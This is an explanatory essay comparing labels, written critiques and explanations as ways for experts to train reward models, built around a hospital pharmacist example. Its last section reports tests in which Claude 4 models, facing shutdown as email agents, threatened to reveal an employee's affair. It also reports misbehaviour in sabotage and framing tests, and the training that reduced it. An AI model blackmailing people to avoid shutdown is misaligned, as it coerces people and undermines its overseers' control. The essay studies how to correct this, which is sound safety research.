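To compare two replies, the pharmacist has to read both and check the dose in each, so two long replies could easily take her twice as long as one. But if both answer the same question about the same patient, she has to look up the correct dose only once.

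Published times for judging ordinary chat replies are shorter than the two minutes in the pharmacy example. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, evaluators took about 57 seconds per verdict. Specialists are more expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons of legal work written by AI models. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour for those from partner firms and $125 an hour for those hired through a data company. The total was $48,500, or about $16 per judgment. At such prices, it matters whether a few careful labels can replace many quick ones.

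### Careful labels or many quick ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this question on models that are now old. They assumed notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a rough one. They used a small language model to produce the rough labels, then trained a larger, 8-billion-parameter model on the rough labels first and the correct ones afterwards. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard reading and reasoning tests.

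The best plan depended on the budget:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only rough labels. Even 640 of them did not teach the model all that rough labels could.
- From $256 to $512, a mixture was best. Rough labels took the model most of the way, after which a dollar spent on correct ones helped more.
- From about $1,024, it was best to buy only correct labels, because there were enough of them to train the model almost fully.

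Averages over three of the tests show how the balance shifts. The share of money follows from the prices:

| Budget | Rough labels as a share of all labels | Share of money spent on them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 47% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Putting two labeled examples before each question raised accuracy by up to 5 points without any extra labeling. The examples could be rough, but the quality of the training labels mattered a lot.

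Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 correct labels were enough to elicit most of the knowledge in a model with 70 billion parameters, but did not reliably do so for one with 8 billion. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model of the time, reached 92% accuracy with ten labels. This supports Shlegeris's suggestion that developers should collect fewer labels and take more care over each. But the models had largely mastered these tasks in earlier training. Teaching a model about a drug interaction that its earlier training didn't cover may take many more examples.

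The rough labels also came from a model, and a hurried human makes different mistakes. Whether the mistakes are random or systematic matters most. Random mistakes cancel out over many cases, so labels that are wrong at random one time in ten would be a bargain at a tenth of the price. But if a labeler always overlooks the kidneys, collecting more of their labels won't remove the mistake.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, work out when such labels start to do harm. Suppose that training on n expert labels leaves an avoidable error of α / n^β, which shrinks as n grows, and that training on a great many cheap labels leaves a systematic error of δ. The expert labels alone become the better choice at

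n* = (α / δ)^(1/β)

With invented values of α = 0.5, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the crossover comes at 100 expert labels. Halving δ, the cheap labeler's systematic error, raises the crossover to 400.

They looked for this crossover in three sets of medical images, using an AI model as the cheap labeler. It came at about 100 expert labels for tissue slides, 20 to 50 for skin lesions and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. Beyond those numbers, adding cheap labels made the classifier worse. The largest losses with the main labeler were between 0.08 and 0.14 in AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 for guessing).

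The crossover also varied widely across chest X-ray conditions, from 50 expert labels for some to over 5,000 for others. The cheap labeler's AUC at identifying X-rays with nothing wrong was 0.284, so it tended to rank the cases backwards, which an average over all conditions would have hidden.

Their practical rule needs only 10 to 50 extra expert labels for testing. Developers train a classifier on the expert labels alone, then compare it with the cheap labeler on the test cases. They add the cheap labels only if the cheap labeler does better. The rule gave the right answer in 39 of 42 settings, including all 30 where the difference was statistically significant. It hasn't been shown to work for reward models, but the pharmacist could try something similar. Before the developers add 10,000 labels from an AI judge, she could compare 50 fresh pairs of replies and check whether the judge agrees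 with her more often than the current reward model does.

Filtering can make cheap labels more useful. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a learned filter that keeps only the labels it predicts are reliable. In strategy games, training on the filtered labels beat training on the same number of correct labels in 8 of 12 combinations of model and budget. The advantage was clearest with 1,000 to 5,000 examples. With 500, the model learned little with either method. Training the filter also requires labeled data, which the comparison doesn't count.

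Giving labelers better tools is another way to improve quality. The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* had the same people judge three similar batches of comparisons with different amounts of help. The starting reward model scored 71.0 on average across standard tests:

| What the labelers had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| The same, with notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
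| The same, with search engines, AI assistants and a detailed procedure | 3.2 |

On these figures, the most careful method would be better per hour unless it took more than eight times as long as the quickest. That ratio is uncertain, because reward models trained on the three batches before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. The gain of 3.2 is too large for this variation to explain. For a pharmacist, the equivalent of the most careful method would be having the patient's kidney results and the drug's label open beside each reply.

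### Labels that only rule out an answer

Some questions cross so many specialties that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist, for example, may still be able to say that a patient's illness isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. The developers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is in her field. A yes gives the correct answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer. Among the questions with a no, let q be the share on which the AI system avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. The estimate of its accuracy is then

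accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The estimate is below 90% because a system can avoid the ruled-out answer and still choose another wrong one.

Labels that rule out an answer contain less information than full answers, so matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy of them, where K is the number of possible answers. For the system above, this is 3.9 labels, so asking specialists to rule out answers saves time only if ruling one out takes less than about a quarter as long as finding the full answer. With 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 labels. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they classified Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the smaller version of that test, they estimated accuracy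 at 11% from ruled-out answers and 19% from ordinary labels, and the margin of error was more than twice as large for the ruled-out answers.

The method worked better on medical abstracts, where combining both types of label reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.96 to 0.73 percentage points. Yin and colleagues also used the labels to guide a program that searches for better ways to organize several calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

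The researchers generated the labels from known answers, without any specialists, so they did not measure how long a cardiologist takes to rule out heart disease or how often that judgment is wrong. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, which an open question to the hospital assistant doesn't have. Yin and colleagues suggest that the method could help with debugging, because the engineer responsible for each component can say when the fault isn't in it. If the pharmacist's team ruled out the prompt this way, it would still have to check the training examples and the reward model.

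### When labels are the best buy

Labels are most useful when failures are common, quick to recognize and varied in cause. The break-even example, whose figures are all invented, shows how much each condition matters. As before, 40 hours of diagnosis have a 50% chance of finding a cause, fixing that cause removes 90% of the mistakes it produces, and every 200 relevant ratings halve the mistakes that remain.

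| Situation | Share of rated replies that must contain a mistake before labeling wins |
|---|---|
| One cause, two minutes per rating | 14% |
| One cause, twelve minutes per rating | 86% |
| Ten equal causes, and each rating helps with all ten | 1% |
| Ten equal causes, and each rating helps with only one | 11% |

Slow ratings make labeling less effective because the pharmacist can complete only 200 instead of 1,200. With ten causes, diagnosis removes an average of only 4.5% of the mistakes, since even a successful search removes only a tenth of them. This greatly favors labeling only if the lessons from one kind of mistake carry over to others. Otherwise, the ratings are also divided among the ten causes, and the threshold hardly changes.

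Replies that ramble or come in the wrong language are therefore good candidates for labeling. The pharmacist notices them in seconds, they may have dozens of causes, and a general preference for short replies in the patient's language covers most of them. The metformin mistake is a poor candidate because it is rare, takes a calculation or a reference book to spot, and may come from a single line in the prompt.

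Labels also don't record the reason for a judgment. Suppose the pharmacist compares thirty pairs of replies, and each time the one she prefers both uses the eGFR and is longer. A reward model that favors length would match all thirty choices. Training against it could produce long replies that still ignore kidney function, and thirty more pairs of the same sort would not expose the fault. Pairing a long reply that gives the wrong dose with a short correct one would separate the two explanations, but she would have to suspect the problem to look for such a pair. If she had written "this one takes kidney function into account" beside her first choice, the developers would have known her reason.

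## Written critiques

A critique records the reason for a judgment, which a label leaves out. But training can't use a critique directly, because it requires an example to imitate or a score to raise. Developers have three main ways to get one of these from a critique.

The simplest way to use a critique is to have the model revise its output and then train it on the revision. The assistant gets its metformin reply and the critique, and writes several new versions. Developers keep the best one and train the assistant to give that answer to the original question without the critique.

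Developers can also leave the critique in the input during training. The model learns which kinds of answers come with praise or with a particular complaint, and developers later ask it for the kind that earns praise. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method, in which the model answers again with the critique in its input and reinforcement learning uses those second attempts to improve the answers it gives without a critique. A variant also trains the model to predict the critique, so that it can later criticize and revise its own drafts.

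The most ambitious approach is to teach a reward model to reason like the expert. The model writes its own critique of each answer before scoring it, and training brings these critiques closer to the expert's. An expert critique used this way can influence the scores of thousands of answers the expert never reads, whereas a revision adds one training example.

### Early results

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, had people write comments on a 6.1-billion-parameter model's faulty solutions to beginner-level Python problems. A second copy of the model, trained on 44 human repairs, used the comments to try to fix programs for 128 other problems and succeeded on 78. The original model then trained on those 78 fixed programs.

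| What the model trained on | Test problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Repairs the second copy made from people's critiques | 36% |

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, describes the result as a rise from 22% to 36%. But 22% is the score after training on the benchmark's own solutions, which made the model worse. The gain is 10 points over the untrained model and 3 points over human repairs, on a test of only 100 problems. Writing a critique and a repair took 27 minutes on average. The researchers don't report separate times for each, so the result can't show whether the critique or the repair was the better use of an hour.

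Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did time each kind of feedback separately. Their annotators worked on short summaries of Reddit posts:

| Task | Seconds per item | Hours for 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two summaries | 61.5 | 85 |
| Write a critique of a summary | 182.5 | 253 |
| Write an ideal summary | 195.5 | 272 |

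Judges preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time after it was trained on 5,000 revisions, and 28.9% of the time after it was trained on the 5,000 ideal summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Comparisons did better than either, in a third of the time. When a reward model trained on them chose the best of 64 summaries, the results beat every method that only trained the summarizing model on written summaries. The test wasn't quite even, because this approach generates 64 summaries for every one it uses and started from a model already trained to follow instructions. Still, an hour of comparisons probably achieved more here than an hour of critiques. Combining critiques and comparisons worked best, and judges preferred the resulting summaries to human ones 50.8% of the time.

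Who writes the critiques seems to matter too. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier test of the method, reports roughly human-level summaries from only 100 critiques, which the researchers wrote themselves. When crowdworkers wrote the critiques, 100 were not enough to beat the existing instruction-following model. Chen and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from how the critiques were written. The researchers had often stated what the new summary should contain.

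*Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023) used about 1,000 records of critiques and revisions to train a model that improved other models' answers. It compared the revised answers with the originals, so the result doesn't show that critiques work better than labels. ALT, a 2024 method that keeps the feedback text in the input, matched a standard reinforcement learning method on summarization with 20% of the training samples. The 20% figure doesn't measure human hours.

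### Ye and Benton's experiments

None of these studies shows how much time an expert could save by writing critiques instead of scoring every answer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closest. It studies the case Shlegeris considers central, in which an expert could judge any one answer but not all of them.

A strong AI model plays the expert. It writes a detailed critique of an answer and then gives a score out of 100. A much weaker model is in training, and another copy of the weaker model serves as the reward model. Ye and Benton tried this on two tasks:

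| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in for the expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Plan the best first experiment for a proposal in AI safety research |
| Training questions | 500 | About 300 |
| Largest gain in the expert's score | 39 points | 18 points |

They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

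gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (best achievable score − starting score)

The expert gave all of these scores. The best achievable score comes from training directly on the expert's scores. For stories, that took about 150,000 of them, judging by the savings that Ye and Benton report. The gap for stories is 39 points, so recovering 35% of it means a gain of about 14 points, and recovering 80% means a gain of about 31.

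The alternative that takes less expert time is to give the weaker model the expert's grading instructions and train against its scores. With this plain prompt, training recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans before over-optimization began.

### Putting critiques into a prompt

One of Ye and Benton's two methods changes only the reward model's prompt. The version with rubrics works like this:

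1. The model in training answers a set of questions.
2. The expert critiques and scores the answers.
3. A strong AI model studies ten of the critiques and writes a rubric for the reward model to follow.
4. The researchers produce 20 rubrics this way for stories, or 10 for research plans. They keep the three that agree best with the expert on a separate set of 800 stories or 960 plans.
5. The model trains for 50 steps against the combined scores from those three rubrics.
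6. The expert scores 100 fresh answers. If the average has fallen by more than one standard deviation, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise training continues from step 5.

For stories, four rounds recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert samples, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training needed. Later rounds added little. For research plans, rubrics also recovered about 35% of the gap, with 30 times fewer samples, but did no better than the plain prompt, which recovered 39%.

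Ye and Benton also tried putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the prompt. A single set of five examples worked poorly because training over-optimized against it sooner than against a rubric. Separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap with 5,000 samples, but the same approach produced no improvement on research plans.

Most of the expert's samples went on checks. A rubric draws on ten critiques, but choosing among rubrics takes 800 scored answers or more, and each look at progress takes another 100. To see why the checks need so many, consider the approximate rule that Ye and Benton derive for whether a training step will help:

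change in the expert's score ∝ average of (expert's score × reward model's advantage)

An answer's advantage is how far the reward model scores it above or below the other answers to the same question. Suppose the expert gives three answers 80, 60 and 40, and their advantages are +10, 0 and −10. The average product is (800 + 0 − 400) / 3 = 133, so training should raise the expert's score. If the reward model ranked the answers in reverse, the average would be −133. Individual scores are noisy. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, and a clean estimate of overall agreement took around 1,000 samples.

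The rule was also too optimistic. It usually predicted gains even while the expert's scores were falling, possibly because quality can collapse suddenly when answers become incoherent or far too long. Measured agreement is useful for choosing between two similar rubrics, but it can't replace having the expert read fresh answers.

A human expert could do most of this checking by giving ratings, because the checks use only her scores. But 3,000 ratings at two minutes each would take the pharmacist 100 hours.

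Ye and Benton compared three ways of choosing answers for the expert to critique: at random, those on which the reward model's repeated scores varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither of the last two improved the reward model's agreement with the expert more than random choice did. Agreement differed more between two prompts built from the same answers than between the averages of the three methods.

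The break-even example's recommendation to search for rare failures still holds despite this result. A critic can find something to fault in almost any story by a small model, but only 2% of the hospital assistant's replies contain the kidney mistake. The test also covered only prompts, which can hold five or ten critiques, so careful selection might still help when a reward model trains on thousands.

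### Training the reward model on critiques

Fine-tuning, which changes the reward model's parameters, worked much better:

1. The expert critiques and scores thousands of answers from the untrained model, and the reward model learns to reproduce the critiques and scores.
2. The model in training then practices against this reward model for a fixed number of steps, between 250 and 800 depending on the version.
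3. The expert critiques a fresh batch of the model's current answers. The reward model learns from these as well, and training continues.

For stories, Ye and Benton tried three amounts of feedback:

| Version | First batch | Each later batch | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |

Full recovery took 3 times fewer samples than direct training, and 80% recovery took up to 20 times fewer. The light version used three times as many critiques as the ultra-light version, but their results did not clearly differ. Ye and Benton attribute the missing 20% mainly to unstable training in later rounds. For Haiku 4.5, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer samples, and batches of 3,000 and 1,500 were enough.

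The first batch has to be large. With few samples, fine-tuning on stories made the reward model agree with the expert less than it had with the plain prompt. Agreement rose above the starting level only with more samples and repeated passes over them. This method is therefore risky for an expert who has time for 200 critiques, and revisions or a rubric would probably make better use of those critiques.

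Later batches matter as well. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model, using reward models from different rounds. Those from rounds 2 and 3 led to full recovery, but the one from round 1, which had learned only from the untrained model's answers, did not. The pharmacist should save some of her hours for answers the model produces later in training.

### Text without scores, and scores without text

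Ye and Benton also trained reward models on each half of the feedback. One was trained to predict the expert's scores without the critiques. It had as much data as the heavy version, but over-optimization began within 200 steps in every round.

Another reward model learned from the critiques without the scores. It read the expert's critique and wrote its own assessment of the story. The researchers discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the reward model to produce the remaining ones without seeing the critique. With the ultra-light amount of data, this recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the reward model also saw the scores. Training on the critiques alone worked better than training on about seven times as many scores.

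Another possible explanation is that reasoning before scoring makes a reward model harder to exploit, whoever taught it to reason. The scores-only reward model gave a number straight away, whereas the other wrote out its reasoning first. A cleaner test would use a reward model that writes out its reasoning but learns only from verdicts. Two other 2026 studies made this comparison, and both used critiques by people.

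### Critiques from people

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. Training such a model only on whether its choice is correct works poorly, because it can guess right half the time. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly prefers one answer about the French Revolution, but its critique describes both answers as factually accurate and praises the structure of the one it chose. The human critic had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct choices.

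AI judges were also bad at spotting flawed critiques without help. In a small sample of 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it could compare the critique's main points with a human critique.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra reward when it made the right choice and its main points matched the human's. An additional model learned to predict this match for training pairs that had no human critique. Averaging their seven test scores gives 63.4% accuracy with the extra reward and 61.6% without it. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first average, which doesn't follow from its own scores.)

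Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, got a larger gain from 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with verdicts only. A strong AI model turned each human critique into a checklist of points that a good critique should cover. Another model learned to write similar checklists for new pairs. The reward model then earned extra reward for correct choices according to

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

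where m is the number of points its critique covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that covers two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had missed both of the others, it would have scored 4/6, or 0.67, so a false statement costs more than an omission.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two base models. These are the average accuracies over seven tests, and every reward model in the table writes a critique before it chooses:

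| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method, as rerun by Li and colleagues | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH, with checklists used only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs | 67.2% | 67.4% |

Human critiques seem to add something beyond the habit of reasoning, but the benefit depends heavily on the method. Most of it came through the 48,000 pairs that nobody had critiqued. With Gemma3-12B, using the checklists only on pairs with human critiques gave no improvement over verdicts.

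Some of the improvement may come from the strong AI model that wrote the checklists. Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 and found that more was better, but the run with no critiques also had no checklists from that model. A run in which the model wrote checklists without human critiques would show how much the critiques contributed.

The improvement carried over to models trained against these reward models. On a test of following precise instructions, a model trained against EnGRICH's reward model scored 87.1%, compared with 83.7% for one trained against the verdicts-only reward model.

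### From samples to hours

Neither of these studies measured how long the critics took, and Ye and Benton's expert was an AI model. *PERSONAJUDGE* has the best recent timing data. Giving reasons added 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to each verdict, and the reasons were the most useful information for predicting how a particular evaluator would judge. But nobody appears to have measured both how long human critics spend and how much a system improves when trained on their critiques.

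A verdict with reasons took about six times as long as a verdict alone. If the pharmacist's critiques were equally slow, Ye and Benton's savings would shrink by roughly a factor of six. The gap would be smaller for long answers, because she has to read the answer either way. For example, a 1,000-word story takes about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the verdict takes one more minute and the reasons another five, a score takes about five minutes in total and a critique about ten.

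| Result | Saving in samples | Hours if a critique takes 6 times as long | Hours if it takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 80% of the gap | 20 times fewer | 3.3 times fewer | 10 times fewer |
| Research plans, 100% | 10 times fewer | 1.7 times fewer | 5 times fewer |
| Stories, 100% | 3 times fewer | Twice as many | 1.5 times fewer |

If critiques are slow to write, full recovery on stories would take more expert time than scoring everything. Even with the 20-fold saving, the pharmacist would have to write about 7,500 critiques. At six minutes each, that would take 750 hours, or almost 19 working weeks, and the pharmacist has only one week.

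Detailed feedback can be much quicker than this. *MINT* (2023) reports 96 seconds for a comment on one step of an AI model's work. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), marking errors by category took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers, while writing an answer took about 15 minutes. The annotators also agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better.

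The same conversion suggests that the human critiques in EnGRICH were worth the time they took. At three minutes each, as in the summary experiment, 12,000 critiques would take about 600 hours. Those hours would produce about 36,000 more comparisons, for a total of 96,000. If gains follow the √log M curve that Aouad and colleagues tested, the extra comparisons would add only about 2%. That estimate is a guess, because the curve describes answer quality, not the accuracy of reward models. Diminishing gains would also explain why comparisons did better in the summary experiment, which had only 5,000 of them. Critiques probably become the better use of time once a team has plenty of labels.

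This assumes that a person's critiques would teach as much as the AI expert's. Claude Opus writes at length and doesn't tire by its thousandth story. Opus and Haiku also come from the same company, and may share standards that a pharmacist and her assistant don't. Shared standards might be one reason the plain prompt did so well on research plans, although Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models need less guidance.

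They ran each method only once or twice, and runs with the same data but different random starting points varied noticeably. The early failure of the scores-only reward model recurred in every round, so it is probably real. The difference between 35% for rubrics and 39% for the plain prompt could easily be due to chance.

### Making each critique count

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) asks that critiques of video descriptions be accurate, complete and constructive. A constructive critique identifies the fault and explains how to fix it. The annotators' task had a built-in test, because each critique had to lead a model to the correct description.

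The pharmacist could use the same test. The critique "Makes no use of the eGFR" is accurate, but the assistant might respond by mentioning the eGFR and keeping the dose. Writing "An eGFR of 25 is below the limit of 30, so the reply should advise stopping metformin" makes that less likely. If the revised reply is still wrong, she knows at once that her critique needs another sentence.

When a reply has many faults, a critique that covers them all can be less effective. Chen and colleagues found that the more bugs a comment covered, the less often their model produced a working repair. They used a small model from 2023, and current models should do better, but giving a weak model one fault at a time may help.

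The senior pharmacist can have an AI model tidy her written critiques. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) had three annotators assess each piece of creative writing, then used Gemini 3 Flash to merge their comments, remove vague ones and resolve conflicts. But three annotators take three times as many hours as one, which a hospital with one senior pharmacist can't spare.

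## Explanations of why an answer is right or wrong

Unlike a critique, an explanation applies beyond a single reply. The senior pharmacist could explain the metformin mistake in four ways:

| Form | What she provides | What developers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words | She highlights "eGFR of 25" in the question | Train the model to rely on that phrase |
| Named feature | She picks "eGFR" and "dialysis" from a list of words | Give those words more weight in every question |
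| Labeling rule | "Fail any reply that continues metformin when the eGFR is below 30" | Run the rule over every stored reply |
| Principle | "When the kidneys clear a drug, check kidney function before giving a dose" | Produce training examples about many drugs |

If the expert takes twenty minutes to write the rule, she could have rated ten replies in that time, but developers can run the rule over all 10,000 of the week's replies.

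### Marking words and naming features

Researchers timed people giving explanations like these long before modern language models. They were training classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories.

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with movie reviews. Annotators decided whether a review was positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that justified the verdict. The researchers then made copies of each review, each without one highlighted phrase, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copies. For a positive review, the requirement was

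score of the review − score of the copy ≥ μ

where μ is a margin that they tuned on reviews outside the test set.

The four annotators who were timed each averaged between 28 and 104 seconds to judge a review. For the same amount of text, judging and highlighting took three of them 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as judging alone, and took the fourth 4.5 times as long.

With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, but they also roughly doubled the work. The next table compares smaller amounts of highlighting with plain verdicts. It counts a plain verdict as one unit of time and a verdict with highlights as two:

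| Training reviews | Reviews with highlights | Units of time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |

Highlighting half of 800 reviews gave about the same accuracy as 1,600 plain verdicts and took three-quarters of the time. For the slowest highlighter, it would take as long as 2,200 plain verdicts, so plain verdicts would be the better choice. The test set had only 200 reviews, so the difference in accuracy amounts to fewer than two reviews. One of the researchers supplied all the highlights used in training, and the published times don't include that person's.

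Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, asked people to judge words shown without a document, such as whether "hurricane" is useful for finding articles about Hurricane Mitch. Judging a word took 2.8 seconds on average, and labeling a document took 14.3. People picked out 65% of the 20 most useful words, whereas a classifier trained on 50 labeled documents found 38%. The researchers multiplied the weight of the approved words by ten and continued training.

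They measured the results in F1, a score that combines how many of the relevant items a classifier finds with how many of its finds are correct. On a scale from 0 to 100:

| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and approved words | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 49 | 60 | 63 |
| Company earnings | 61 | 73 | 80 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 35 | 60 | 71 |
| Middle East politics | 14 | 29 | 32 |
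| Hurricane Mitch | 4 | 60 | 8 |

People judged the words in advance, and the researchers replayed those judgments in simulations. Each round showed at most ten words, so seven documents and their words would take up to about 300 seconds, nearly as long as 21 documents. The last two columns therefore compare roughly equal amounts of human time. Plain labels did somewhat better on four topics, but the approved words did far better on the hurricane, probably because articles about it were so rare that ordinary labeling seldom found one. The kidney mistake appears in only 2% of replies, so in rarity it is closer to the hurricane than to baseball.

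*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) later combined both kinds of question in an interactive tool that let people switch between words and documents as they worked.

### Rules that label data

A labeling function is a short program that labels the cases it covers and skips the rest. Functions written by one expert will sometimes give the same case different labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) estimates how reliable each function is from its agreements and conflicts with the others. It then combines their labels and trains an ordinary classifier on the result.

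Ratner and colleagues tried this with 15 biomedical researchers at a workshop. The task was to find mentions of married couples in news articles. The participants had seven hours to learn the method and write functions, including 2.5 hours for the writing. For comparison, the team trained classifiers on seven hours of crowdworker labels, about 2,500 labels at 10 seconds each. The average F1 was 30.4 with functions and 20.9 with labels. One participant wrote no functions, and eight of the other 14 matched or beat the labels. Individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, so the average gain doesn't guarantee that any one expert will do better with functions.

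This comparison is at equal time, including the time spent learning the method. An expert who already knew the method would have needed only the 2.5 hours. But everyone in the study could program, which many pharmacists can't.

In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) let people explain their labels in English. An annotator might write that two people are married because "her husband" comes just before the second name. A program turned each explanation into several possible rules, then discarded any that gave the wrong label to the example the annotator was explaining or gave every example the same label.

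Thirty explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, and the F1 scores were:

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000–10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause a disease | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000–3,000 |
| Interacting proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150–300 |

This was about 2.5 to 50 times faster than labeling. Hancock and colleagues report 5 to 100 times, but they count inputs, and an explanation took twice as long as a label. The speedup was largest for married couples, the rarest target, at 8% of the test cases compared with 22–23% for the other two. With 10,000 labels for that task, plain labeling scored 55.0 and overtook the explanations, because the rules make some mistakes that careful labelers don't.

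A language model can read an explanation directly, so converting it into rules is no longer necessary. CH-Wang and colleagues' marked passages are a recent counterpart to the movie highlights, and marking them added little time to a comparison. The large 2026 experiments on teaching reasons to language models measured the tokens they used but not how long an expert takes to write a reason.

### Why Claude blackmailed people

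In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published tests in which AI models faced fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model working as a company's email agent learns that an employee plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes:

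1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was rewarding this behavior by accident.
2. Other training, such as training in skills, was having a harmful side effect.
3. The safety training had a gap. In situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of fiction about dangerous AI.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats, whereas the tests asked Claude to act alone and use tools such as email. Several experiments support this:

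- Better safety examples greatly reduced the misbehavior.
- So did 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the later training stayed the same.
- Adding descriptions of tools to the chat exercises made Claude improve faster on the tests, even though no exercise required a tool.
- Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, as if some of its safety training applied only to a character called Claude.
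- Further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvements. Behavior kept improving, even in a model without the special training.

The last result counts against the first two causes, but I think only weakly against the second. Its reinforcement learning used exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it didn't test the suspected skills training. The other results show that filling the gap works. A gap would explain this, but a fix can also work on a problem with a different cause, so the diagnosis is plausible but not conclusive.

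### Correct actions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behavior to reduce its misbehavior in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, collected responses and kept about 10,000 in which the AI behaved well. Training on these reduced the average rate of misbehavior across the tests only from 22% to 15%.

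The researchers then gave the AI extra instructions, such as to think carefully about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and collected its responses. They removed these instructions before training. The AI still behaved well in every example, but now it often also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks on both sides and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

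| Added training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with correct actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence that reasons help, because both datasets show correct behavior in the same kind of scenario. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

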